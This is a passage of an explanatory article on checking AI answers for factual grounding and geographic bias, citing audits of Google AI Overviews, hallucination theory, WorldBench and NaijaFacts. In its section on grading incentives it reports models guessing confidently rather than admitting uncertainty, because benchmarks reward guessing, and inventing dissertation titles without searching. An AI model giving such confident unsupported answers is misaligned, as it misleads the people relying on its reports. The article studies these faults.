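# Checking AI outputs for factual grounding and geographic bias

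## What is checked: factual grounding, geographic bias and external references

Generative AI systems answer questions about every part of the world. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already use these systems to choose holidays, buy homes and plan cities. Some statements in the answers are false or have no source. A model may also be wrong about some countries more often than others, or rarely mention some countries. Finding either fault requires comparing the output with an external reference, meaning a source outside the model such as a statistical table, a fact-check, a map database or a set of web pages.

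Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time by picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The likelihoods come from patterns in the training data, a very large body of writing. Google advises website owners that generative models "don't retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words", as quoted in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026). A likely sequence is often true, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

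Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents relevant to the question and the model answers from them. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, work roughly this way.

### Accuracy and grounding

A statement is factually accurate if it is true, and factually grounded if an identifiable source outside the model supports it. Suppose someone asks a model for the population of a small town. If the model answers 48,000 from its training data and links to a tourist page that gives no population, the answer is ungrounded even if 48,000 is right. An answer of 31,000 copied exactly from a council page would be grounded, but false if the town has grown in the twenty years since the page was last updated.

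*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point formally. K is the set of claims in an answer, E is everything the evidence supports, and T is the truth about the question. The answer is grounded when K lies inside E. Its error is the size of the mismatch between K and T, which counts both false claims and missing true ones. E and T can each contain claims that the other lacks, so neither grounding nor correctness implies the other. Grounding is easier to check because a checker needs only K and E, not T, but an answer that passes can still be wrong.

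AI answers are very often correct without being fully supported by their sources. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Oumi of 1,609 AI Overviews, using hard factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited sources. Another 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. A report carried by the Miami Herald called such answers "ungrounded" and said they are hard for readers to check. The 39% figure can easily be misread, because correctness was judged only on the question asked, while support was judged on every claim in the overview, including side remarks. Oumi sells tools for building detectors like the one it used in the test.

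The opposite mismatch also occurs, though less often. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested memory systems, which let AI agents look things up in past conversations. With one system, SimpleMem, the source conversations fully supported 82.3% of answers, but only 73.6% of answers were both fully supported and correct. The other 8.7% were fully supported but wrong.

A model that is better than another at keeping to a supplied document may be worse at answering factual questions from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, scored 15 models on each task. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the documents and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. These models are old by now, and the memory questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the change in ranking between the two tasks matters more than the scores themselves.

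A source can also be real but unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored each assistant's responses for support from any source, then for support from credible sources only. The two scores differed for every assistant.

### Four forms of geographic bias

Geographic bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats places. It can show up in how accurate the model is about them, how often it mentions them, how it rates them, and whose sources it uses. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

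Unequal accuracy is the most familiar form. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, a review of the field, cite a test of 20 models with error rates 1.5 times higher for Sub-Saharan African countries than for North American ones. An older case shows what such an error can look like. Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT a question about San Jose in Batangas, a province of the Philippines, and got an answer that fitted San Jose, California. The better-known place had displaced the right one. (Many studies compare a Global North with a Global South, roughly the richer and poorer regions of the world. They draw the boundary in different places, so their figures seldom line up exactly.)

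Unequal appearance concerns how often a model mentions a place. Janowicz and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 the request "Name a country, please." 200 times, independently, and got Japan 168 times. When they changed the wording to "Please name a country.", Canada became the most common answer, with 104. A default place is one that a model names repeatedly when many others would do. Outputs full of default places have low geographic diversity, meaning that few places appear in them, or that places appear very unevenly. Models can also mention places unnecessarily. In *Location Not Found* (2026), an average of 17.5% of responses gave the correct local answer and then added unneeded US norms.

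Unequal rating arises when a model scores places on some quality. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) examined language models with extra training for decision tasks on five subjective topics, including attractiveness and morality. Every model gave lower ratings to regions with worse socioeconomic conditions on all five topics. Rich countries do not always get higher ratings. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models consistently associated Western industrialized countries with credibility and resilience, but gave lower ratings to dominant powers, Western or not, on a task about breaches of international law.

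Unequal use of local sources is probably the hardest form of geographic bias to notice, because the answer may have no other fault. An account of a flood in Malawi could be accurate and have a working citation for every sentence, yet rely entirely on newspapers in London and New York and leave out local reporting.

A checker can judge grounding from a single answer by reading the source, but geographic bias usually shows only across many answers. "Japan" is a correct reply to a request for a country, and the bias appears only when the other 167 replies that also say "Japan" are counted. Similarly, a mistake about Batangas is evidence of bias only if someone shows that such mistakes are more common for lesser-known places. A reader can spot uninvited US norms in a single answer, but it still takes a count to show that they are systematic.

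### The checking procedure

Checks for factual grounding and geographic bias follow much the same procedure. The checker takes an output, extracts the part that can be compared with a reference, finds that reference, compares the two, groups the results by place, and acts on them.

A population figure or a country's name can be checked as it is, but a longer answer first needs to be split into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. For example, "Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, lies about 1,280 metres above sea level" contains two claims, one about the city's status and one about its elevation, and a source may support only one of them.

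Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, carried out the first steps on a large scale. They ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days, saved the AI Overviews, split them into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% and did not address another 7.0%. The second figure is less certain because the crawler skipped social media and saw only the open part of paywalled pages, so it may have missed support for some of those claims. It is not clear that better sources would have helped, because the quality of the cited sites was largely independent of whether the pages supported the claims.

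Oumi found support for only 67% of the same product's claims, a much lower share. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Oumi asked hard factual questions, while Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending. Oumi also compared each claim with the specific passage cited, while Xu and colleagues used the main text of the whole page, so a claim supported only in a later paragraph would fail Oumi's check but pass theirs. A percentage of "unsupported" claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text the claims were checked against.

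Differences in reference coverage, the share of true facts about a place that the reference contains, can distort geographic comparisons. Suppose a reference contains 90% of the relevant facts about one country and 40% of those about another, and a model makes only true statements about both. If the checker fails every statement the reference doesn't cover, the model will score about 90% on the first country and 40% on the second. This gap looks like bias in the model but comes entirely from the reference.

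Short answers distort scores in a different way. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a score that counts only the share of supported claims rewards a model for stating one safe fact and leaving out the rest. The study measured this with Formula 1 data, for which it had a complete list of relevant facts. The model with the highest share of supported claims covered only 46% of the relevant facts. A model that gave short answers to questions about unfamiliar countries would also score very well on this measure.

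Checking a whole set of outputs for skew requires a reference distribution, which is the spread of answers that an unskewed set should resemble. Liu and colleagues describe bias as a systematic deviation from such a distribution. Janowicz and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o invent residents of greater Los Angeles and compared the 381 usable ones with public demographic statistics. Hispanic or Latino people made up 35.43% of the invented population, a smaller share than in the 2020 figures. The choice of reference is fairly clear in that case, but less so for a prompt such as "name a country". Equal shares for all countries and shares proportional to population are both defensible, and the same outputs would be judged differently depending on which is used.

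### Grouping by place: the regional accuracy gap

It is easy to skip the grouping and report one overall score. The regional accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on comparable questions about two regions, and an overall score can hide a very large one. Take a test with 900 questions about region A and 100 about region B:

| | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
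| Region A | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Region B | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

Overall accuracy can hide a large gap between regions. Suppose 90% of the questions are about region A and 10% are about region B, and a model answers 95% of the A questions and 60% of the B questions correctly. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, despite a gap of 35 percentage points. If it failed every question about region B, the total would still be 85.5%. The total can even improve while the gap widens. With 97% on A and 50% on B, overall accuracy rises to 92.3% and the gap grows to 47 points. Some studies report the ratio of error rates instead of the difference, which in the first example is 40% to 5%, or eight to one.

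The 35-point gap is evidence of geographic bias only if the questions are comparable across regions. A test that asks about capitals in one region and rural districts in the other measures difficulty as much as geography. With only 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on region B's score is nearly ten points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 45 points.

Real measurements show the same effect. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 13.7% of searches overall, but on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. In *Seeing Is Locating*, the decision models were more accurate than a set of image classifiers on one photo collection, but their errors were three to five times more clustered in space. Choosing by average accuracy would have meant picking the models with the more geographically uneven errors.

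### When a check can run

The options for dealing with a fault depend on when the check happens. Before release, a developer can put thousands of questions to a model, group the results by region, and delay the release if the gap is too wide. Just before an answer appears, the system can look for support for that single answer, then correct it, withhold it or attach a warning. This works well for grounding but poorly for geographic bias, because with only one answer there are no results to group by region, although a warning can draw on what earlier tests found about the region. After deployment, the developer or an outsider can sample the answers that people actually get, as both Oumi and Xu and colleagues did.

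Google describes checks before launch, before a response appears and after launch. Google (2025) reports evaluations of its models and applications before and after launch. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains to website owners how the company checks responses and links. According to *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), that document covers checks before a response appears and continuing evaluation afterwards. Testing before launch does not catch everything. Google (2024) wrote that it had tested AI Overviews extensively before launch, but the same post also had to explain the feature's "odd results".

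Proactive validation means checking outputs before people rely on them, either before release or before an answer appears. A check after deployment comes too late for people who have already read the answer, though its findings can go into the tests for the next release. Proactive validation can be manual. In the guidance that Schwartz quotes, Google also tells website owners to fact-check all AI-generated text by hand before publishing it.

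## Why generative models do not check their own facts or geographic balance

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to get better at predicting each next piece of a very large body of text. This stage has no step that looks up whether a statement is true. In post-training, they adjust the model further with sample conversations, people's preferences and tasks with known answers, so that it follows instructions. This stage often compares the model's answers with an answer key, but the finished model doesn't have that key when it answers.

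### Likely text and rare facts

Pretraining penalizes the model by −log p for each text, where p is the probability the model gave that text. The penalty shrinks as p grows, whether or not the text is true. If the training data often repeats a wrong elevation for Lusaka, the wrong figure becomes a likely continuation. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model learns from examples of fluent writing with no labels marking statements as true or false.

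Some theories of hallucination, the usual name for plausible falsehoods in a model's output, also define it without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is anything the source documents contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, which is closer to a test of grounding than of accuracy.

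Removing every falsehood from the training data would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every training text is true. Their proof links producing statements to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements to sort are valid and half are random errors. The model sorts them by probability, and any statement that it rates above 1/|E| counts as valid. The error rate of the model's own output then obeys

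error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and its training data yield statements above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

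Pretrained models make more errors on facts that rarely appear in their training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

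Kalai and colleagues do not compare regions, but their argument suggests that models should make more errors about places that are rarely written about. Their examples of facts that may appear only once in the training data include those in obituaries and the minutes of town meetings. The population of a rural district that few people write about online is more like an obscure person's birthday than the name of a capital city, which appears many times. On this account, models should make few errors about a well-documented district even in a poor country, because errors depend on how often the training data repeats a fact.

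Repetition in the training data does not fully explain hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these tend to appear in many places, such as reading lists and personal web pages. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neural networks may store such details less reliably than databases do. The proof also covers only pretrained models. By contrast, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

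### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is likely to be wrong, but the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has any chance of being right, guessing therefore earns more on average than declining. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

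Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. The expected score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, and should decline. With a 90% chance it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and should answer.

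How models rank on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. But if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

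Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

Test scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which methods developers keep and which models they release. Some developers also train on the tests' questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes training on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, where any response without the expected number earns zero, so declining to answer is never rewarded. The paper argues that the resulting habit of always producing an answer carries over to other tasks.

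It is less clear how many errors come from this incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the two experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model lacks the knowledge in both cases, and the only difference is what an honest reply would be.

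### Why some places dominate

Rare facts are unevenly spread around the world because the training data is. Two older photo collections used to train image classifiers give an idea of the scale. According to Liu and colleagues, 45% of the images in the 2011 release of ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, the United States supplied 32%, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. Classifiers trained on these collections labelled photos from the United States and Australia more confidently than photos from Ethiopia and Pakistan. They also did badly on pictures of bridegrooms in tests with more local images. This evidence is preliminary, and it concerns photos rather than the text used to train today's chatbots.

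Mai and colleagues argued in 2023 that collecting data for language models on such a large scale probably lets well-covered regions dominate, and that any product built on a model can inherit this bias. Besides the San Jose mix-up, they describe a question that GPT-4 got wrong because the correct answer, Washington, New York, is far less well known than Washington State or Washington, D.C.

Frequency in the training data does not readily explain which place a model names by default. Janowicz and colleagues point out that the default country can change with a trivial rewording or from one model version to the next, which is odd if the model only reproduces the most common example in its data. Sampling settings also matter, because a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness) can turn a modest preference in the data into a strong default in the output. If a model gives Japan 1.5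 times the probability of Canada, it names Japan 1.5 times as often as Canada at a temperature of 1, but almost four times as often at 0.3.

Post-training may further narrow the range of places a model names. Liu and colleagues found that newer models do not necessarily name a wider range of places than older ones, and they think current training methods probably reduce the variety. Janowicz and colleagues suggest that the narrowing could come from changes in alignment, the training that makes models behave as developers intend, or from efforts to limit hallucinations. Their work provides no direct experimental support for either explanation, but the second is plausible because a famous zoo is a safe answer to "name a zoo", and a grader who marks one answer at a time would give it full marks every time.

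A model also cannot easily detect geographic skew across its answers, because it generates each one from that user's prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or stored notes the product supplies. Neither the model nor the user has access to the answers given to everyone else. The provider can find the pattern if it keeps the answers and counts them.

A model could give geographically balanced answers without seeing its other answers, just as a fair die gives balanced results over many rolls without any memory of earlier ones. A developer could have a program draw the country at random, but would first have to decide what share each country should get, and the model's conversations do not supply that reference distribution. Pushing for variety without a reference distribution can create new errors. Janowicz and colleagues recall that Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black and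 Asian soldiers in Nazi Germany, probably through an over-correction meant to make its images more diverse.

### Self-checks without an outside source

A developer can have a model check its own work by asking it to review its answer, or by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how well they agree. Neither method needs an external reference, so both are easy to apply to any topic or place.

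Agreement checks work best on what researchers call confabulation, where a model answers without enough knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that such answers tend to be arbitrary and to contradict each other across repeated attempts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), which an agreement check would have caught.

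Sampling a model several times and comparing its answers would not catch an error that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability q on each attempt, two attempts will agree on it with probability q². This probability is negligible for a randomly invented birthday, but at q = 0.95 two attempts agree on the wrong answer about 90% of the time, and five attempts all agree on it 77% of the time. If the model always confuses a small town with its famous namesake, no number of samples will reveal the mistake.

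In a 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple agreement check on four leading models released in 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It kept the first answer if they were and declined to answer otherwise. The error figures below are calculated from two published scores, one of which deducts a point per error, so rounding may shift them by a point.

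| | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check | Share of remaining answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed correct answers, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason to leave it out. Between 13% and 37% of the answers that passed were still wrong. Some of these were presumably the same mistake made twice, and others may have been different mistakes that the model wrongly judged consistent. SimpleQA is a hard test, so error rates in everyday use should be lower, but passing the check is weak evidence that an answer is true.

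The same experiment gives indirect evidence about how well models review their own answers. In one version, each model was told always to answer, and it picked the better of its two attempts. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. Choosing between two answers is a narrower task than criticising one, but the small gain makes sense. A model reviews an answer with the same training it used to write it, so if that training lacked the right fact, reviewing will not supply it.

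Reviewing an answer should help more when the answer can be worked out from the question. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and reached the right total. But models do not always make such simple checks. Janowicz and colleagues asked five models, five times each, to invent an island nation of 60 million people and list its 30 largest cities. None kept the cities' combined population within the national total, and many exceeded it before the tenth city. Adding up the cities' populations would have revealed the error without any outside source.

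Agreement between replies is also the wrong test for geographic balance. GPT-5.1 named Japan in 168 of 200 independent replies, so two replies picked at random would agree about 70% of the time. Two replies from a model that spread its answers evenly over all countries would almost never agree. A developer who used agreement as a sign of quality would therefore favour the skewed model.

Even sophisticated text comparisons do not remove the need for evidence. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, reviewed 64 studies of fact-checking with language models and stressed the importance of validated external evidence. They note that a text can score highly for similarity to another in wording or meaning and still be factually wrong.

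### What current products check

Today's systems have some ways to check facts. Many search the web, run code and cite pages, and developers train some of them to decline to answer. Models also carry some information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity can help predict whether its answer is accurate, and that pretrained models' probabilities are often well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse.

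Search gives a model a source outside its training data, and it should help most with facts that are rare in that data but easy to find online. It only helps if the model uses it, however. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation in May 2025, none of them searched and all three gave wrong titles. Search can also fail to return a clear answer, and if answers are graded only as right or wrong, guessing still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Citations make an answer easier to check, but someone still has to compare each claim with the cited page, as Xu and colleagues did for Google's AI Overviews. A working link also doesn't show whether the search favoured foreign sources over local ones.

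Running code makes calculations more reliable. Janowicz and colleagues describe how models from 2023 and 2024 worked out directly whether two areas on a map overlapped, whereas systems from 2025 load the boundaries into a program and compute the answer. But the program does not check whether the boundaries are correct. If the system fetches the outline of the wrong San Jose, the answer will be wrong even if the calculation has no errors.

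Training a model to decline is harder than the expected-score formula suggests. *KARL* (2026) found that models stopped declining altogether under simple right-or-wrong rewards. With fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, models declined so much early in training that they stopped discovering correct answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also describes models drifting towards answering nothing, and reports that recovery is possible but extremely slow.

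Telling a trained model the penalty for errors helps only partly. The four models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question. Better judgement about when to decline would reduce false statements about poorly documented places, but people asking about those places would get fewer answers.

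None of these tools compares answers across users. Search may add less familiar places to an answer when the question calls for research, but the system probably won't search when asked to name a country or invent a character.

Janowicz and colleagues warn that search and code tools may reduce visible errors while leaving faults in the model's own representation of the world, which can then reappear in later tasks. A system might answer every direct question about a country correctly by searching, but still use a distorted picture of that country when it writes a story or drafts a plan without searching. A developer who tests only the direct questions would miss the fault.

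## Official statistics as the reference: WorldBench and NaijaFacts

Official statistics cover countries fairly evenly, because international bodies publish the same statistics for nearly every country, rich or poor. A checker can ask a model the same question about each of 200 countries, such as what share of people have electricity, and compare each answer with the published number.

### WorldBench and the size of errors

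*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) did this with 20 language models from 2023. It is the source of the 1.5-fold difference in error rates that Liu and colleagues cite. The models are long out of date, but later tests build on its design.

Moayeri and colleagues picked 11 World Bank indicators, including population, unemployment, maternal deaths and CO2 emissions per person. An average of 202 countries had data for each indicator, which gave 2,225 questions per model. Each prompt told the model to reply with a number only, gave a worked example about Switzerland, and then asked about the country being tested. A program extracted the number from the reply. For the correct value, the researchers averaged whatever figures the Bank had published for the previous three years.

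If the model answers a and the Bank's value is b, the error is

|a − b| / max(a, b)

For a country of 20 million people, an answer of 15 million has an error of 5/20, or 0.25, and an answer of 25 million has an error of 5/25, or 0.20. An answer of 200 million, with one zero too many, has an error of 0.9. The measure never exceeds 1, so a single absurd answer can't dominate an average, but it gives overestimates a slightly lower error than underestimates of the same size.

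The mean error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, which gives the factor of 1.5. This "error rate" measures how far off the answers were and doesn't directly measure how often they were wrong. Errors were also larger for poorer countries, rising from 0.346 in the high-income group to 0.480 in the low-income group. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions.

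Part of the regional gap seems to come from the prompt. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced Switzerland with Mali in the worked example, the error of the 15 open models they retested fell from 0.515 to 0.466 for Sub-Saharan Africa and rose from 0.346 to 0.379 for North America. This roughly halved the difference between the two regions, and Sub-Saharan Africa was no longer the worst region. One plausible reason is that when a model has no reliable figure, it gives an answer closer to the number in the example, and Switzerland's numbers are closer than Mali's to those of other rich countries. North America had the lowest error with either example.

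Replies that named the World Bank as their source were no more accurate than the rest, with a mean error of 0.465 across 650 such replies. A model can evidently name the right source without reproducing its figures.

The researchers left out the roughly 11% of replies that contained no usable number, so a model that declined to answer about the countries it knew least would look better on them. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, has the opposite problem, because it counts whether a model gave a number but not whether the number was right. Hung asked Llama-3 8B, a small open model, for the 2025 values of eight AI-related statistics in 213 countries and territories. The model gave a number or fact in 11.4% of its replies. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so it could hardly have known most of these values, and "I do not have this data" was often the best answer. With only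 eight questions per country, the rankings are also unstable. Angola, for example, is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numbers.

### NaijaFacts: separating language from knowledge

Moayeri and colleagues asked all their questions in English. People in Nigeria may ask in Hausa or Yorùbá, and a model can then fail either because it never learned the fact or because it learned the fact but cannot produce it in that language.

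In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) designed a test to tell these apart. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and then translated them into English. Most ask for a demographic or health figure, such as the average number of children per woman. A few ask about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for. The researchers then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, using a close equivalent where changing only the country's name would sound odd. Across five languages and three countries, this gives 1,500 questions for each model.

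The Nigerian answers come from official sources, mainly the National Population Commission's *2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey*, a household survey that interviewed 39,050 women. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant looked up the figures in official publications, and the question writers checked and corrected them.

Eight models answered the questions from memory, without search. Six were large general models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, were small open models with extra training in African languages. Claude Opus 5 also judged every answer as right or wrong. It accepted rounding and differences in wording, and counted refusals as wrong.

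The average accuracy of the eight models, in percent, was:

| Language of the question | About the UK | About the US | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.9 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.2 | 35.1 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 33.5 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.2 |

Only the country changes within a row, so differences there reflect how much the models have learned about each country, which Afolabi and colleagues call the knowledge effect. Only the language changes within a column, so differences there show the language effect. A model that has learned Nigeria's fertility rate but handles Yorùbá badly will be right in the top row and wrong in the bottom one. A model that never learned the rate will be wrong in every row.

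In English, the models were about 30 percentage points less accurate on Nigeria than on the UK and US. On the Nigerian questions, they were only 9 points less accurate in Yorùbá than in English. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is a larger problem than language. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language, while the three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and US in English.

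The 9-point drop for Nigeria understates the effect of language because accuracy was already low in English. Accuracy in Yorùbá was 56% of accuracy in English for questions about Nigeria and the UK, and 53% for questions about the US, so the proportional loss was nearly the same for all three countries. The effect of country was also consistent, with accuracy on Nigeria at 41% of accuracy on the UK in both languages. The two effects roughly multiply, so questions about Nigeria in Yorùbá got correct answers less than a quarter as often as questions about the UK in English.

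The models behind these averages differed widely. On British and American facts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, but Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy. For the strongest models, then, the gap is almost entirely due to missing knowledge rather than trouble with the languages.

Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for the answers in English. Accuracy barely changed, rising on average by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and half a point for Pidgin, and falling by less than a point for Hausa and Igbo. If the models had known the facts and only struggled to write them in Yorùbá, accuracy should have recovered. They infer that a model that fails a Yorùbá question about Nigeria does not know the fact. In some cases that must be wrong, since the same models answered 20.1% of the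 Nigerian questions correctly in English and only 11.2% in Yorùbá. The experiment rules out trouble with writing the answer, but a model could still misread the question or fail to connect it with a fact learned in English.

Extra training in a language did not supply the facts either. N-ATLaS was trained on about 200,000 Igbo samples, as many as in Hausa or Yorùbá, and got 6% of the Igbo questions right. But it is far smaller than the general models, so its low scores are weak evidence of how the same training would affect a large one.

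### How much the Nigerian gap depends on the questions

The 2024 survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, so the questions are not independent samples of what models know about the country. A model that had absorbed that one report could have answered most of them. Models averaged 8.6% on the survey questions and 59.8% on the 11 questions about the statistical system. The test compares the Nigerian results with results on British and American questions, whose answers come from a wider range of publications.

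The survey is also recent. Its final report, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), came out in October 2025. AfroLlama-V1 dates from 2024 and the version of Qwen3 from July 2025, so neither could have trained on the report, although some headline figures may have circulated earlier. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on the 2006 census, with 9.2% correct. But only three questions draw on that census, which is too few to settle whether the age of the data matters, and one is about how many population classifications the census used. Moayeri and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared countries on figures from the same few years and still found a gap.

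Claude Opus 5 judged all the answers, including its own, but this is a smaller worry for the comparison between countries. A judge that favoured its own answers would distort the ranking of models, but to create a 30-point gap across all eight models, it would have to grade answers about Nigeria more harshly. However, no person or second model checked its verdicts. There are also too few questions to rank models with close scores. The margin of error on one model's score is about nine points either way, so the three best models on Nigeria, which scored 28%, 28% and 29% in English, are effectively tied.

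The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence, but uneven training data remains a reasonable explanation. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that online prominence cannot explain the Nigerian result, because models score about the same on the US and the UK even though the US is far more prominent online. This doesn't follow, because both countries may be so well documented that further text adds little, while Nigeria is still below that point.

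### Difficulty with numbers and difficulty with places

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues built English question sets for all 54 African countries, each with 118 to 125 questions. Software fetched the statistics directly from the World Bank and from the international programme behind the Nigerian survey, so no model could miscopy them. They tested only Claude Opus 5, which again judged its own answers.

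The model answered 96% of the questions on culture correctly, 98% of those on politics and 26% of those on statistics. A test made up only of the easy questions, on things like capitals, leaders and landmarks, would make the model's knowledge of Africa look almost perfect. Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. These scores mainly reflect performance on the statistical questions, which made up most of the test.

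The split between 96% and 26% does not by itself show a bias against Africa, because models might be equally bad at statistics everywhere. Models also did poorly on numerical questions about the United States, a rich and heavily documented country, in *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025). It tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census and other official data, local news and local Reddit forums. The best score was 56.8% on the non-numerical questions and 15.5% on the numerical ones. A numerical answer had to fall within 2% of the official value, so for a median household income of $60,000, it had to be between $58,800 and $61,200.

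Models can thus do very badly on statistics about the United States, at least below the national level, so a country's wealth doesn't guarantee accuracy. Some of the low African score must come from the same difficulty with numbers. But the three-country test used the same questions for each country, and Nigeria still scored about 30 points below the UK and US. This matched comparison exists only for Nigeria. Nobody asked the model the 54-country test's questions about the UK or US, so the gap for the other 53 countries is unknown.

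### Events in the news

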